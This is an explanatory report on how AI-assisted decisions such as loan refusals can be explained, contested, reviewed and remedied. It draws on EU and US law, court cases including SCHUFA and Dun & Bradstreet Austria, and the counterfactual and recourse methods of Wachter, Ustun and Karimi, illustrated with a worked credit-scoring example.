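# Designing AI oversight around contestability and recourse rather than explanation

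## What a person can be owed when an AI system decides against them

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to decide or help decide who gets a loan, a job, a treatment or a benefit. A typical system uses facts about a person to predict something, such as whether she will repay a loan, and compares the prediction with a cut-off. Some predictions turn out wrong, and some are based on wrong facts. These systems can affect very large numbers of people. The CAF, the French family-benefits agency, uses a model to predict welfare fraud across 13 million households and flags about 100,000 of them a year for detailed investigation, according to *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025).

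When an AI system decides against someone, the law can require whoever uses it to explain the decision, or it can give the person a way to challenge the decision and have it corrected. Lawmakers often do some of both, but research has been less balanced. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that computer scientists have concentrated on telling people what to change about themselves to get a different decision, while work on reviewing and correcting wrong decisions has lagged far behind.

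An adverse decision is one that refuses, ends, cuts or worsens something a person wanted or had. The affected person is the one the decision concerns, and the decision maker is the agency or company that uses the AI system and is accountable for the result.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by a simple rule, with income and debt in thousands of euros:

Score = 2 × income − 3 × debt − 15 × missed payments

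The bank approves anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant earns €30,000, owes €10,000 and has one missed payment on her credit file. She gets 60 points for her income and loses 30 for her debt and 15 for the missed payment, which leaves her with 15, so the bank refuses her. But the missed payment belongs to someone else. Without it, she would score 30 and be approved.

The applicant is invented, but errors like hers are not unusual. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of public records that belong to a different person with the same name. They point out that people often cannot see such errors, because they usually know only the features (information about them that a model takes as input, such as income) that they entered themselves. Researchers also study rules like the bank's, which adds up weighted features. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher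 and Liu (2018) built tools for such models and tested them on credit scoring.

The example assumes that the rule is sound. One could dispute whether a missed payment should lower a score by 15 points, or whether the bank should score people by formula at all. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, class such questions as "justification", which concerns the use of a model for everyone it scores. The applicant's narrower complaint is that the bank said no when its own rule, applied to her facts, gives a yes.

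### Six things she might get

Notice means that the bank tells her it has decided against her and that an automated system took part. Without it, she may never learn that there is anything to dispute. Notice can also come before the refusal. The European Union's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, in the copy on the legal site LawPlayer, requires member states to ensure that consumers are told within 30 days when a database registers arrears in their repayments. That may not help this applicant, because if the database has confused her with someone else, the letter might go to that person.

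An explanation is an account of how or why a particular decision came out as it did. The bank could tell her that she scored 15 and needed 20, or that her missed payment cost her 15 points. It could also give her a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Changing any one of the three features would have been enough:

| What would have had to be different | Score | Can she bring it about? | Does it point to the error? |
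|---|---|---|---|
| Income of €32,500 instead of €30,000 | 20 | Yes | No |
| Debt of about €8,330 instead of €10,000 | 20 | Yes | No |
| No missed payment on file | 30 | No, the payment history is in the past | Yes |

All three statements are true, but only the last would prompt her to call the bank. Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage applicant over a debt-to-income ratio that it got wrong. A counterfactual reveals the mistake if it happens to mention the wrong figure, but such errors tend to be random, so nothing ensures that it will.

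Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to get a better future decision by changing her own features. "Earn €2,500 more" is recourse, and the advice is correct. If she finds extra work and applies again, she scores exactly 20, the cut-off, and gets the loan. But the false missed payment is still on her file, and without it she would score 35. If her income later falls by €500, the lender will turn her down again under the same rule. Other lenders who read the file will also hold the missed payment against her.

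A good recourse tool can also leave out the information a person needs to find an error, as the table shows, because it suggests only changes that the person can make. Ustun and colleagues' method, for example, leaves alone anything that its users have marked as unchangeable, such as age. Anyone setting it up for this bank would presumably mark past payments the same way. The tool would then offer her the first two rows and drop the third, the only one that could have led her to the error. Huang and Grote notice the same split with characteristics such as race and gender, since a person who suspects discrimination wants to know what happens when those change, while a person who wants advice can't use the answer.

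Contesting a decision means saying that it was wrong and asking for it to be reconsidered, as when an applicant writes to the bank that the missed payment on her record is not hers. A decision is contestable if the affected person can do this and have it reconsidered. Contesting differs from recourse partly in timing, because it aims to change a past decision, while recourse aims to change a future one. Huang and Grote, who draw this distinction, add that it concerns the person's purpose and not the information she uses. Someone planning her next application may need to know what decided the last one, and someone contesting a refusal may cite a policy change that the institution has approved but not yet introduced.

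Recourse takes the decision as correct, whereas contestation starts from the presumption that it may be mistaken. Freiesleben and colleagues formalise this contrast in several levels. Advice on getting a loan next year suits both the bank and the customer, but a complaint about this year's refusal sets them against each other. Huang and Grote observe that the institution may prefer that the customer not find the error, since finding it could reduce trust in the institution or expose it to liability. People can also contest a decision without a lawsuit. The 14 regulation experts whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed distinguished judicial from non-judicial channels and individual from collective action.

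Review is the reconsideration itself, and it can be an empty formality. A clerk who feeds the same file into the same formula will get 15 again and can report in good faith that the bank has checked. Meaningful human review needs a person with the evidence, understanding and authority to change the result. Here, that person must be able to ask where the missed payment came from and overrule the score. How much evidence the applicant needs depends on the stage. Huang and Grote separate evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision. Her letter denying the missed payment might be enough to trigger a review, but the bank may want to see statements from the lender that reported it before overturning the decision.

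A remedy puts a wrong decision right through reversal, repayment, compensation or correction of records. The applicant may need more than one. If the bank approves the loan but leaves her credit file uncorrected, the next lender may make the same mistake. Correcting the file alone would not compensate her for the more expensive loan she took elsewhere in the meantime. If the mix-up arose because somebody matched records by name alone, other people may have the same fault in their files without knowing it. System-wide correction means using what her challenge revealed to fix their files too, which does not happen automatically when her own case is resolved.

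The Consumer Credit Directive lists several of these items separately. When a lender assesses creditworthiness with automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8), which LawPlayer also reproduces, entitles the consumer to "human intervention". This means she has the right to request a clear explanation, to express her point of view, and to request a review of the assessment and the decision. She can request a review, but the paragraph does not entitle her to a corrected result. Article 19 separately requires complaint procedures for people who want to challenge what a credit database holds about them, which is closer to what this applicant needs. Member states had to apply the rules from 20 November 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported when the directive appeared. Germany's new credit law starts on that date, according to Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November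 2026*. Spain was late. In October Brussels gave it two months to adapt its law, and the new guarantees for borrowers were not yet in force, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026).

### Two meanings of "recourse"

Lawyers and computer scientists use the word "recourse" for different things. In law and administration it means a route to redress. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists "provide recourse on decisions" among departments' duties. In a transcript on openparliament.ca, a member of a Canadian parliamentary committee spoke of recourse methods for people who want to challenge administrative decisions. In this sense, the loan applicant has recourse if she can get someone to deal with the false record.

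The standard definition of recourse in computer science comes from Ustun and colleagues: "the ability of a person to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model". Because the model is fixed, the person has to change. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, compare the legal meaning with several technical ones and call them similar, but their leading example shows how much the meanings differ. A bank denies a software engineer a mortgage, and they ask why the bank rejected her and what she can do to get the loan in the future. They do not ask whether the bank was right to reject her. Unless the bank relaxes its policy, they write, the individual "must expend effort to change their situation".

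Some papers conflate the two senses of recourse. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) describes algorithmic recourse as a way of reversing unfavourable decisions and adds that it enables people to contest them, although the studies it builds on mostly examine how individuals would need to change their attributes. This confusion matters in practice because a bank could sincerely announce that its scoring system offers recourse to every applicant, yet have no procedure for removing someone else's missed payment from an applicant's record. In this report, "algorithmic recourse" always has the forward-looking sense, and "contest", "review" and "remedy" refer to what a lawyer would call recourse.

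### What accountability adds

People often defend explanations by saying they make decision makers accountable. How far they do so depends on what accountability means, and researchers on algorithms commonly use a definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European governance, and his forums include parliaments, courts, audit offices, superiors and journalists. *Accountability Capture* (2025) still uses his definition for record-keeping around AI systems.

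An explanation supplies the first part of accountability. If the bank sends the applicant a flawless account of her score but refuses to discuss it, nobody has questioned the bank or judged its conduct, and it has no consequences to face. Bovens holds that transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, and that the possibility of sanctions "makes the difference between non-committal provision of information and being held to account". He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" so that he can include ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but can still secure redress. He counts a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decision among these consequences, and that is what the applicant wants.

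Even the first part requires more than many explanations provide, because Bovens requires the actor to justify as well as explain. "With €2,500 more you would have been approved" describes how the formula behaves but gives no reason to trust the record that the formula used.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) holds that being harmed through blameworthy action almost always makes a person a member of the forum, with the power to demand explanations. That seems right, but the applicant cannot impose consequences on the bank herself, so she needs another body that can. Bovens allows for this, since in his account the forum that exposes a fault can be different from the institution that enforces a correction.

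Algorithmic recourse fits the scheme worst, because accountability in Bovens's sense requires the actor to answer for what it has already done. If the applicant earns another €2,500, the bank never has to answer for the first refusal.

### Where the disagreement lies

Few people in this debate would give the applicant only one of the six things. They disagree about which of them lawmakers and designers should secure first, and there are four main positions:

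- Explanation should come first, because a person who does not know why the bank refused her cannot tell whether to accept the refusal, change her finances or fight.
- Advice that people can act on should come first, because most of them want the loan more than they want an account of how they lost it.
- A right to contest should come first, because only a challenge that can end in a reversal makes the decision maker answer for a mistake.
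- Oversight should not wait for individuals at all, because regulators and independent testers can find faults that the people affected would never spot.

Much of what a refused applicant is owed depends on facts that someone could check. One is whether she needs an explanation to contest the decision, or whether seeing her own file would be enough. Another is whether she can trust an explanation from a bank that is better off if she never finds the error. It also matters whether people in her position appeal, whether they win when they do, and who would review the appeals if the bank refused ten thousand people in an afternoon.

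## The case for explanation first

Advocates of putting explanation first argue that when a bank refuses an applicant, her other protections are of little use until she knows why. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends this view in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that the Washington, D.C., school system used to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure without being able to explain it.

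### Vredenburgh's argument

Her argument has six premises:

1. A right limits what decision makers may do. It is justified if it protects a weighty and widespread interest against a threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and has a tolerable cost.
2. People have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", meaning the ability to represent their interests to decision makers and to pursue them within an institution's rules.
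3. This interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid.
4. Opaque decision-making threatens it, whether the opacity comes from software or from officials.
5. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
6. Decision makers can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.

Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, and she calls a cost tolerable if nobody could reasonably reject it. Informed self-advocacy covers having a say in the rules, arranging one's life to meet them, and getting mistakes corrected. These support each other. For example, spending years building up a good credit record makes sense only if you can expect someone to fix the errors in it.

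The third premise extends the argument to private companies. An applicant can avoid one bank, but she can hardly do without credit if she needs it for housing or education. Vredenburgh therefore counts an institution as non-voluntary when it distributes goods that people need for a fair chance in life, even if nobody forces them to apply.

The explanations she has in mind are general, so the decision maker doesn't have to reconstruct everything the software did in a particular case. A "normative" explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it. For example, a bank might explain that it deducts points for a missed payment because people who miss one default more often. A "causal" explanation gives the rule and some general facts about how people come to satisfy it.

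General information can still expose an individual error. If the bank in the earlier example published its formula, the applicant could enter her income, her debt and, as far as she knows, no missed payments, and find that she should have passed. She would then know from the refusal that something was wrong. Vredenburgh gives a real case from Australia, where the government estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. This produced false debts for people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

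The fifth premise is the hardest to defend, because plain evidence of wrongdoing sometimes seems to be enough for a complaint, even without an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, took personality tests as part of the applications, and got none of the jobs. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, and Behm, who had bipolar disorder, suspected discrimination. His father filed a complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, although no employer had explained a rejection. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and that most people in Behm's position would not have understood what the "red" score meant.

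That reply is limited because the other applicants lack a lawyer, and a free adviser, which Vredenburgh herself wants people to have, could have drafted the same complaint from the same evidence. Her argument is stronger where even an adviser would need to know the decision maker's reasons.

### Judging the grounds of a decision

Some employers check applicants' credit scores, which they treat as a sign of trustworthiness. An applicant who learns that her score counted against her may not know why it mattered. If the employer also has to say what the score is supposed to show, she can object that debt is a poor guide to honesty. Vredenburgh doubts that credit scores are a good proxy for trustworthiness, and she points out that outsiders often can't tell what a feature is a proxy for.

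*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) similarly argues that a person can accept every fact in her file and still dispute the reasoning behind a decision. Access to the data and the system's accuracy figures won't help her do that. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A borrower rejected because of her rental history could not raise that objection without knowing that the bank had used her rental history.

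The law can also demand an explanation once there are grounds for suspicion, as Vredenburgh describes in American employment law. One rejected applicant rarely has proof of discrimination, so the law relies on statistical patterns. Under one rule of thumb, a protected group's hiring rate is a warning sign if it is 80% or less of the rate for the most successful group. The employer must then justify its procedure. She thinks this works better than requiring employers to state their motives in every case, since a biased employer can usually offer a respectable motive.

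### What giving reasons does when nobody appeals

A lender that must send each rejected applicant a letter giving the main reasons for the refusal has to find out what its model relied on. If it would be embarrassed to put those reasons in writing, it has a motive to change the model before anyone complains. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American regulator of consumer lending, gives this as a reason for requiring such letters. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB says they help to prevent discrimination as well as to identify it, because creditors must "affirmatively explain their decisions".

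This argument also has a moral version. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that automated systems sometimes violate those duties. If they are right, a bank that can't say what its model took into account may wrong an applicant even if she never contests the decision.

The evidence on whether explanations improve decisions is mixed. Critics of explainability argue that accuracy is what matters. Buijsman answers that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions when a person has the final say. In one experiment he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. They scored 53.9%, while a control group without the advice scored 55.5%, largely because participants kept their first answer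 72% of the time when the system disagreed with them. In another, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates, and those with a highly accurate system did worse than those with a less accurate one, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

Explanations might help people see when to follow a system and when to overrule it, but the common kinds, including counterfactuals and scores for how much each feature mattered, have made little or no difference in several studies. Buijsman points out that participants who saw these explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do, so the explanations had probably failed to explain its behavior. In a few other studies, researchers designed explanations to make a particular task easier to check, and people relied less on wrong advice. The argument that explanations improve decisions therefore depends on a kind of explanation that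 few systems now provide.

### Models that people can read directly

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the decision, not from the model's own workings. For example, the method might train a simpler model to imitate the complex one and then describe the simpler one. Such an explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what actually produced the decision.

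Vredenburgh would let institutions decide with a complex model and explain its decisions with simpler rules that are approximately true of it. She recognizes that a misleading simplification could give people an illusion of understanding. A lender can avoid this problem by using a model that is simple enough to read. The bank's formula is simple enough, and so, usually, is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions. The lender can then use the rule itself as the explanation, and the applicant does not have to trust that a second model copied it correctly.

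Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They weaken the usual objection to simple models, which is that they predict less well and would therefore refuse more people who would have repaid. The studies don't prove that a simple model will do as well for every lender, but they do mean that a lender who wants to use an opaque one should have to show its benefit.

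Where an opaque model really is better, an institution can avoid using it for decisions that need explaining. Buijsman gives an example from Zerilli and colleagues of a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score high enough. An employee assesses all other claims without AI. The employee approves many of these too, and can give reasons for every rejection.

### The European right to an explanation

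Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have largely settled who must provide this information and what it must contain.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA sent her the score and a broad outline of its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not reveal the factors or their weights. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

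If the court had accepted that last point, OQ might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain because it decided nothing, and the lender could not have explained a score it had only bought. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU closed this gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost everyone whose score was too low. This reasoning presumably would not apply where a lender gives the score little weight.

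The second case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act, even though the agency had disclosed nothing more.

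CK then took the matter to an administrative court in Vienna. The court noticed that the information the agency had given her suggested that her credit standing was very good, although she had been refused a €10 contract because of its assessment. It appointed an expert to say what she would need to check the agency's account. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and scores from the six months before and after hers.

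The CJEU did not adopt that list. It held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The agency must let her understand which of her data it used, however complex the system is. If the Vienna court confirms that the result the agency gave her differed from the one that led to the refusal, the agency must also explain why.

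The CJEU rejected a bare formula because of what it thinks an explanation is for. It held that the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to help people exercise their rights under Article 22(3) to express their point of view and contest the decision. People who can't understand the reasons for a decision can't make full use of those rights. This supports the view that explanation comes first, at least in time, but it also makes explanation a means of exercising those rights.

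The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. This is a weakness in the ruling, because a counterfactual explanation of this kind could leave the bank's applicant unaware of the false missed payment. Another part of Article 15 addresses this by giving people access to the data so that they can check them, but the applicant would have to know to ask for both the data and the explanation.

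Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that EU law precludes an Austrian rule that generally denied access where a trade secret was at stake. A company therefore cannot refuse access just by invoking secrecy, though the person may have to rely on a judge who has seen information she has not. The process can also take years. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK's first victory, and the case then went back to Vienna.

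### Adverse-action notices in American lending

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an adverse-action notice, which must either give its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. According to the CFPB's 2023 circular, the statement of reasons must include the principal ones and accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The word "actually", which the CJEU also uses, rules out a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

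To help lenders comply, the regulations include a sample form with a checklist of common reasons. In the circular, the CFPB objected to lenders ticking whichever box comes closest, as those with complex models might do. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that lenders may not rely on the checklist if its reasons don't accurately and specifically identify their actual reasons.

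How much a notice helps depends on which reasons count as principal. The bank's applicant lost 30 points for her debt and 15 for the missed payment. A notice that listed both would lead her to the error, but one that listed only the largest deduction would lead her to pay down her debt, which wasn't the problem.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which dealt with notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. The National Consumer Law Center's library records that withdrawal but doesn't list one for the 2023 circular. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and its regulations, so it doesn't depend on either circular. In July 2026 National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reported the agency's position that lenders that use proprietary and machine-learning models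 must still meet their disclosure responsibilities.

### Whether this holds AI to a higher standard than people

Loan officers and doctors can't always explain their judgements either. The ethicist A. J. London, whose argument Buijsman discusses, points out that doctors have often used effective treatments before anyone understood why they worked. A hospital that rejected an accurate diagnostic system because nobody could explain it would miss diseases that the system could have detected. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue against demanding more justification for automated decisions than for other decisions in similar areas of policy.

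Vredenburgh's argument largely escapes this objection because it isn't about AI in particular. Her opening example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and executed without ever learning the charge. She would require reasons from any institution people can't avoid, and British employment guidance and American credit law already require them from human decision makers. She allows that the rules might be stricter for algorithms, partly because she thinks algorithms are easier to explain. Buijsman adds that even when people explain themselves imperfectly, others can judge what they say, and that the practice has probably survived in high-stakes settings because it improves decisions.

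Karlan and Kugelberg's second objection is harder to meet. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. Vredenburgh doesn't estimate how common they are. She could reply that people also need explanations to plan, which matters to everyone who applies for credit, not just those a lender has wronged. But planning requires only the general rules, which a bank could publish. If Karlan and Kugelberg are right that these cases are rare, the case for explaining each refusal is weaker than the case for publishing the rules.

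### Whether ordinary people can use explanations

An explanation has to be both true and simple enough to use, and these requirements may conflict when the model is complex. Vredenburgh presents this as a dilemma, in which a simple account may leave out what mattered and an accurate one may be useless to anyone who can't afford an expert. Tailoring an account to each person would cost decision makers too much.

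Her solution is to combine general rules with free experts. She cites Indiana, which tried an automated system to decide who was eligible for welfare. People received notices that said "failure to cooperate". Before, they could have called a caseworker and learned that a signature was missing, but now, as a state senator complained, they had nobody to call. The notice gave a reason, but people couldn't use it without someone to interpret it. An adviser who sees many such cases can also spot patterns that no single applicant would notice.

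How much this would cost depends on how many people need help. Vredenburgh would reserve human experts mainly for decisions that impose harms or withhold entitlements, and she would accept AI advisers for many others. She would forbid an opaque system for high-stakes decisions if it leaves people no chance to understand how to meet its rules. This conclusion is demanding because a right to explanation can then sometimes determine which models an agency may use.

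Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the kind of explanation that would satisfy our reasons for wanting one is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. If she is right, even an expert provided free of charge may have little to work with. The objection is strongest for opaque models and much weaker for a formula like the bank's, which can be read directly.

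Judging a system by its outcomes can also miss errors in individual decisions. Buijsman considers proposals to publish a system's goals, error rates and biases without explaining its inner workings, and grants that this would help people object to the system as a whole. But a lender with an excellent record could still refuse an applicant because of someone else's missed payment, and she could not learn this from its error rate.

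## The case for showing people how to get a better result

Those who would put usable advice first argue that a refused loan applicant usually wants the loan. Researchers in algorithmic recourse have found ways to compute, for each applicant, a set of changes that would get her approved next time.

### The nearest approved version of the applicant

The standard method comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. When developers train a model, they hold the data fixed and adjust the model's weights until its predictions fit. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse. They hold the weights fixed and adjust one person's data until the output reaches a chosen target, while staying as close as possible to the data they started from. They look for the x′ that solves

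min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the list of the person's actual features. For the bank's applicant it is (30, 10, 1), for her income and debt in thousands of euros and her one missed payment.
- x′ is the altered list that the method is looking for.
- f is the trained model with its weights fixed, so f(x) is her score of 15.
- y′ is the target, here the cut-off of 20.
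- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two lists.
- λ (lambda) sets how heavily missing the target counts against extra distance.

The squared term is zero when the altered applicant scores exactly 20. If λ is very small, the best solution leaves her features unchanged and misses the target, so Wachter and colleagues solve the problem, raise λ and solve it again until the result is close enough. They also start the search from several random points, and the different answers can give a person more than one option.

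They measure distance by dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between one person's value and the median, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over all features of |x − x′| / MAD

Suppose the MAD among the bank's applicants is €8,000 for income and €4,000 for debt. Earning €2,500 more is then a distance of 0.31 and owing €1,670 less is a distance of 0.42, so the method picks the income change. Using this measure also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the answer short.

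The changes a search suggests depend heavily on how it measures distance. Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test scores. With an ordinary squared distance, the search gave students a race of 0.3 or −0.4, although the data only allowed 0 and 1. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the search proposed grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. The MAD distance got rid of the absurd grades. But for both Black students in the sample, the search still reached an average prediction by raising their test score and changing their race to white. That reveals something about the network, but neither student could use it as advice.

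### The cheapest change she can make

Ustun and colleagues replace distance with cost, and they consider only changes that a person could make:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The action a is a list of how much she changes each feature, and x + a is her file afterwards. The model approves her if f(x + a) = +1. A(x) is the set of actions available to someone with her features, so it excludes getting younger, losing a doctorate or holding half a credit card. The cost is zero if she does nothing and never falls as a change gets bigger.

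Suppose raising her income by €1,000 takes the applicant 4 units of effort and repaying €1,000 of debt takes 3. She could make up the 5 points she lacks by earning €2,500 more, which takes 10 units, or by repaying about €1,670, which takes 5. Repaying debt is the better plan, although raising income came out ahead on the distance measure. Mixing the two wouldn't help, because a unit of effort gains her one point through debt and only half a point through income.

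Lenders don't have effort figures like these. Ustun and colleagues estimate effort from how far a change would move someone in the population's ranking. In one version, going from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as harder than going from the 50th to the 55th. In their tests, an off-the-shelf solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest action or prove that none existed. They repeat the search to build a "flipset", a list of different ways to flip the decision, and suggest that American lenders could include this list in the adverse-action notice.

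They also used the method to audit models before anyone relies on them. In one test they trained two credit models, one on data from everyone and one on data that left out people under 35, and set both to approve 10% of applicants. Under the first model, the median young adult who was refused needed to move some feature by at least 14 percentiles to be approved. Under the second, the figure was 66. A lender could use an audit like this to find out whether a model bought from elsewhere requires much larger changes from some customers than from others.

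### When one change brings another

Both methods treat features as if a person could change one and leave the rest alone. Wachter and colleagues did this on purpose. They wanted people to be able to check their data for mistakes, which they thought could reasonably be treated as independent of each other, and they considered it too hard for companies to build accurate models of how features affect one another. For advice, though, the links matter. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore search over actions in the world, using a causal model that gives an equation for each feature:

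minimise cost(A; x), subject to h(x\*) ≠ h(x), where x\* = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

A is a set of actions, and h is the bank's yes-or-no decision. F is the set of equations that produce a person's features from their causes and from factors particular to her. F⁻¹ inverts those equations to recover the particular factors, and F_A then uses them to compute x\*, the file she would actually have after acting. Two further conditions require that she can take the actions and that the file is plausible.

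Suppose each extra €1,000 the applicant earns also adds €200 of debt, perhaps because the better job is further away and she has to finance a car. In thousands of euros, her debt is then 0.2 × income + u, where u is the part that has nothing to do with her income. The calculation has three steps:

1. Recover u from her present file. Her debt is 10 and 0.2 × 30 is 6, so u is 4.
2. Set her income to a new value, such as 32.5.
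3. Work out what follows. Her debt becomes 10.5 and her score 65 − 31.5 − 15 = 18.5.

The bank would refuse her again, although she raised her income exactly as the simpler methods recommended. Each extra €1,000 now gains her 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 points, so she must earn about €3,570 more, at a cost of about 14 units.

Links between features can also help people. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a man earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The nearest counterfactual requires him to save another $5,000. But in the example, people save 30% of what they earn, so a $10,000 raise would also add $3,000 to his savings and qualify him with about half the effort. For 50 people from a German credit dataset, the older approach recommended actions that took on average 39% more effort under one model and 65% more under another.

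Those savings depend on the causal model being right. Karimi and colleagues assumed a causal diagram, fitted its equations to the data, and then used the same equations to judge the advice. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) acknowledges that in practice nobody knows the true causal model. Later versions of the method infer the model from data and look for actions that will probably work. A bank would have to defend its guess that a better job brings €200 of debt rather than €400.

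### Why it might matter morally

Huang and Grote trace the moral case for recourse to two accounts. In one, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argue that recourse is a fundamental good for people whose plans extend over time. To plan her life, a person needs institutions that she can predict and understand, and that are open to correction. If she knows what would get her approved, she can succeed through her own actions rather than luck, and then get what she wanted the approval for, such as a house near her work.

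Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) start from the capability approach in philosophy, which judges how well off people are by the real options they have for doing and being what they value. A right to reapply is not much of an option if nothing the applicant can do will change the decision. On this account, advice must be something she can act on, and it must be varied enough to suit different people. For example, someone caring for a parent can't take extra shifts, but she might be able to borrow less.

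These arguments explain why explaining a decision might not be enough. Ustun and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly transparent and still give some people no way to change the outcome, and they conclude that lawmakers should treat recourse as a separate goal. But the argument about planning holds only if the advice is still valid once the person has followed it, and the argument about real options holds only if there is something she can do to change the outcome.

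### Applicants who can do nothing

The bank's formula technically gives everyone recourse, because income has no upper limit. Someone like the applicant but with four missed payments would score −30. To reach 20, she could repay all €10,000 of her debt and earn another €10,000 a year, at a total cost of 70 units. Ustun and colleagues warn that recourse can be superficial in this way when a model requires drastic changes.

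Other models leave people with no way to get a better result. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, give an invented example with 150 borrowers and two yes-or-no features, whether someone has applied before and whether she is at least 60. Each feature can change from no to yes but not back. The most accurate model refuses all 42 people with two yeses, and none of them can change that result, including the 15 who would have repaid.

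To find such people in real data, Kothari and colleagues list every combination of features that a person could reach by permitted actions, and run the model on each one. If the model rejects them all, this proves that the person has no recourse. They did this for three credit datasets and three kinds of model. One was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the bank does, and the other two combine many decision trees. The table shows the share of refused people who had no recourse.

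| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit (5,842 people) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit (1,000 people) | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268 people) | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

If anything, these figures are too low. Kothari and colleagues ruled out only changes that were indisputably impossible, so they count a person as having recourse even if her only route is a change she could never make.

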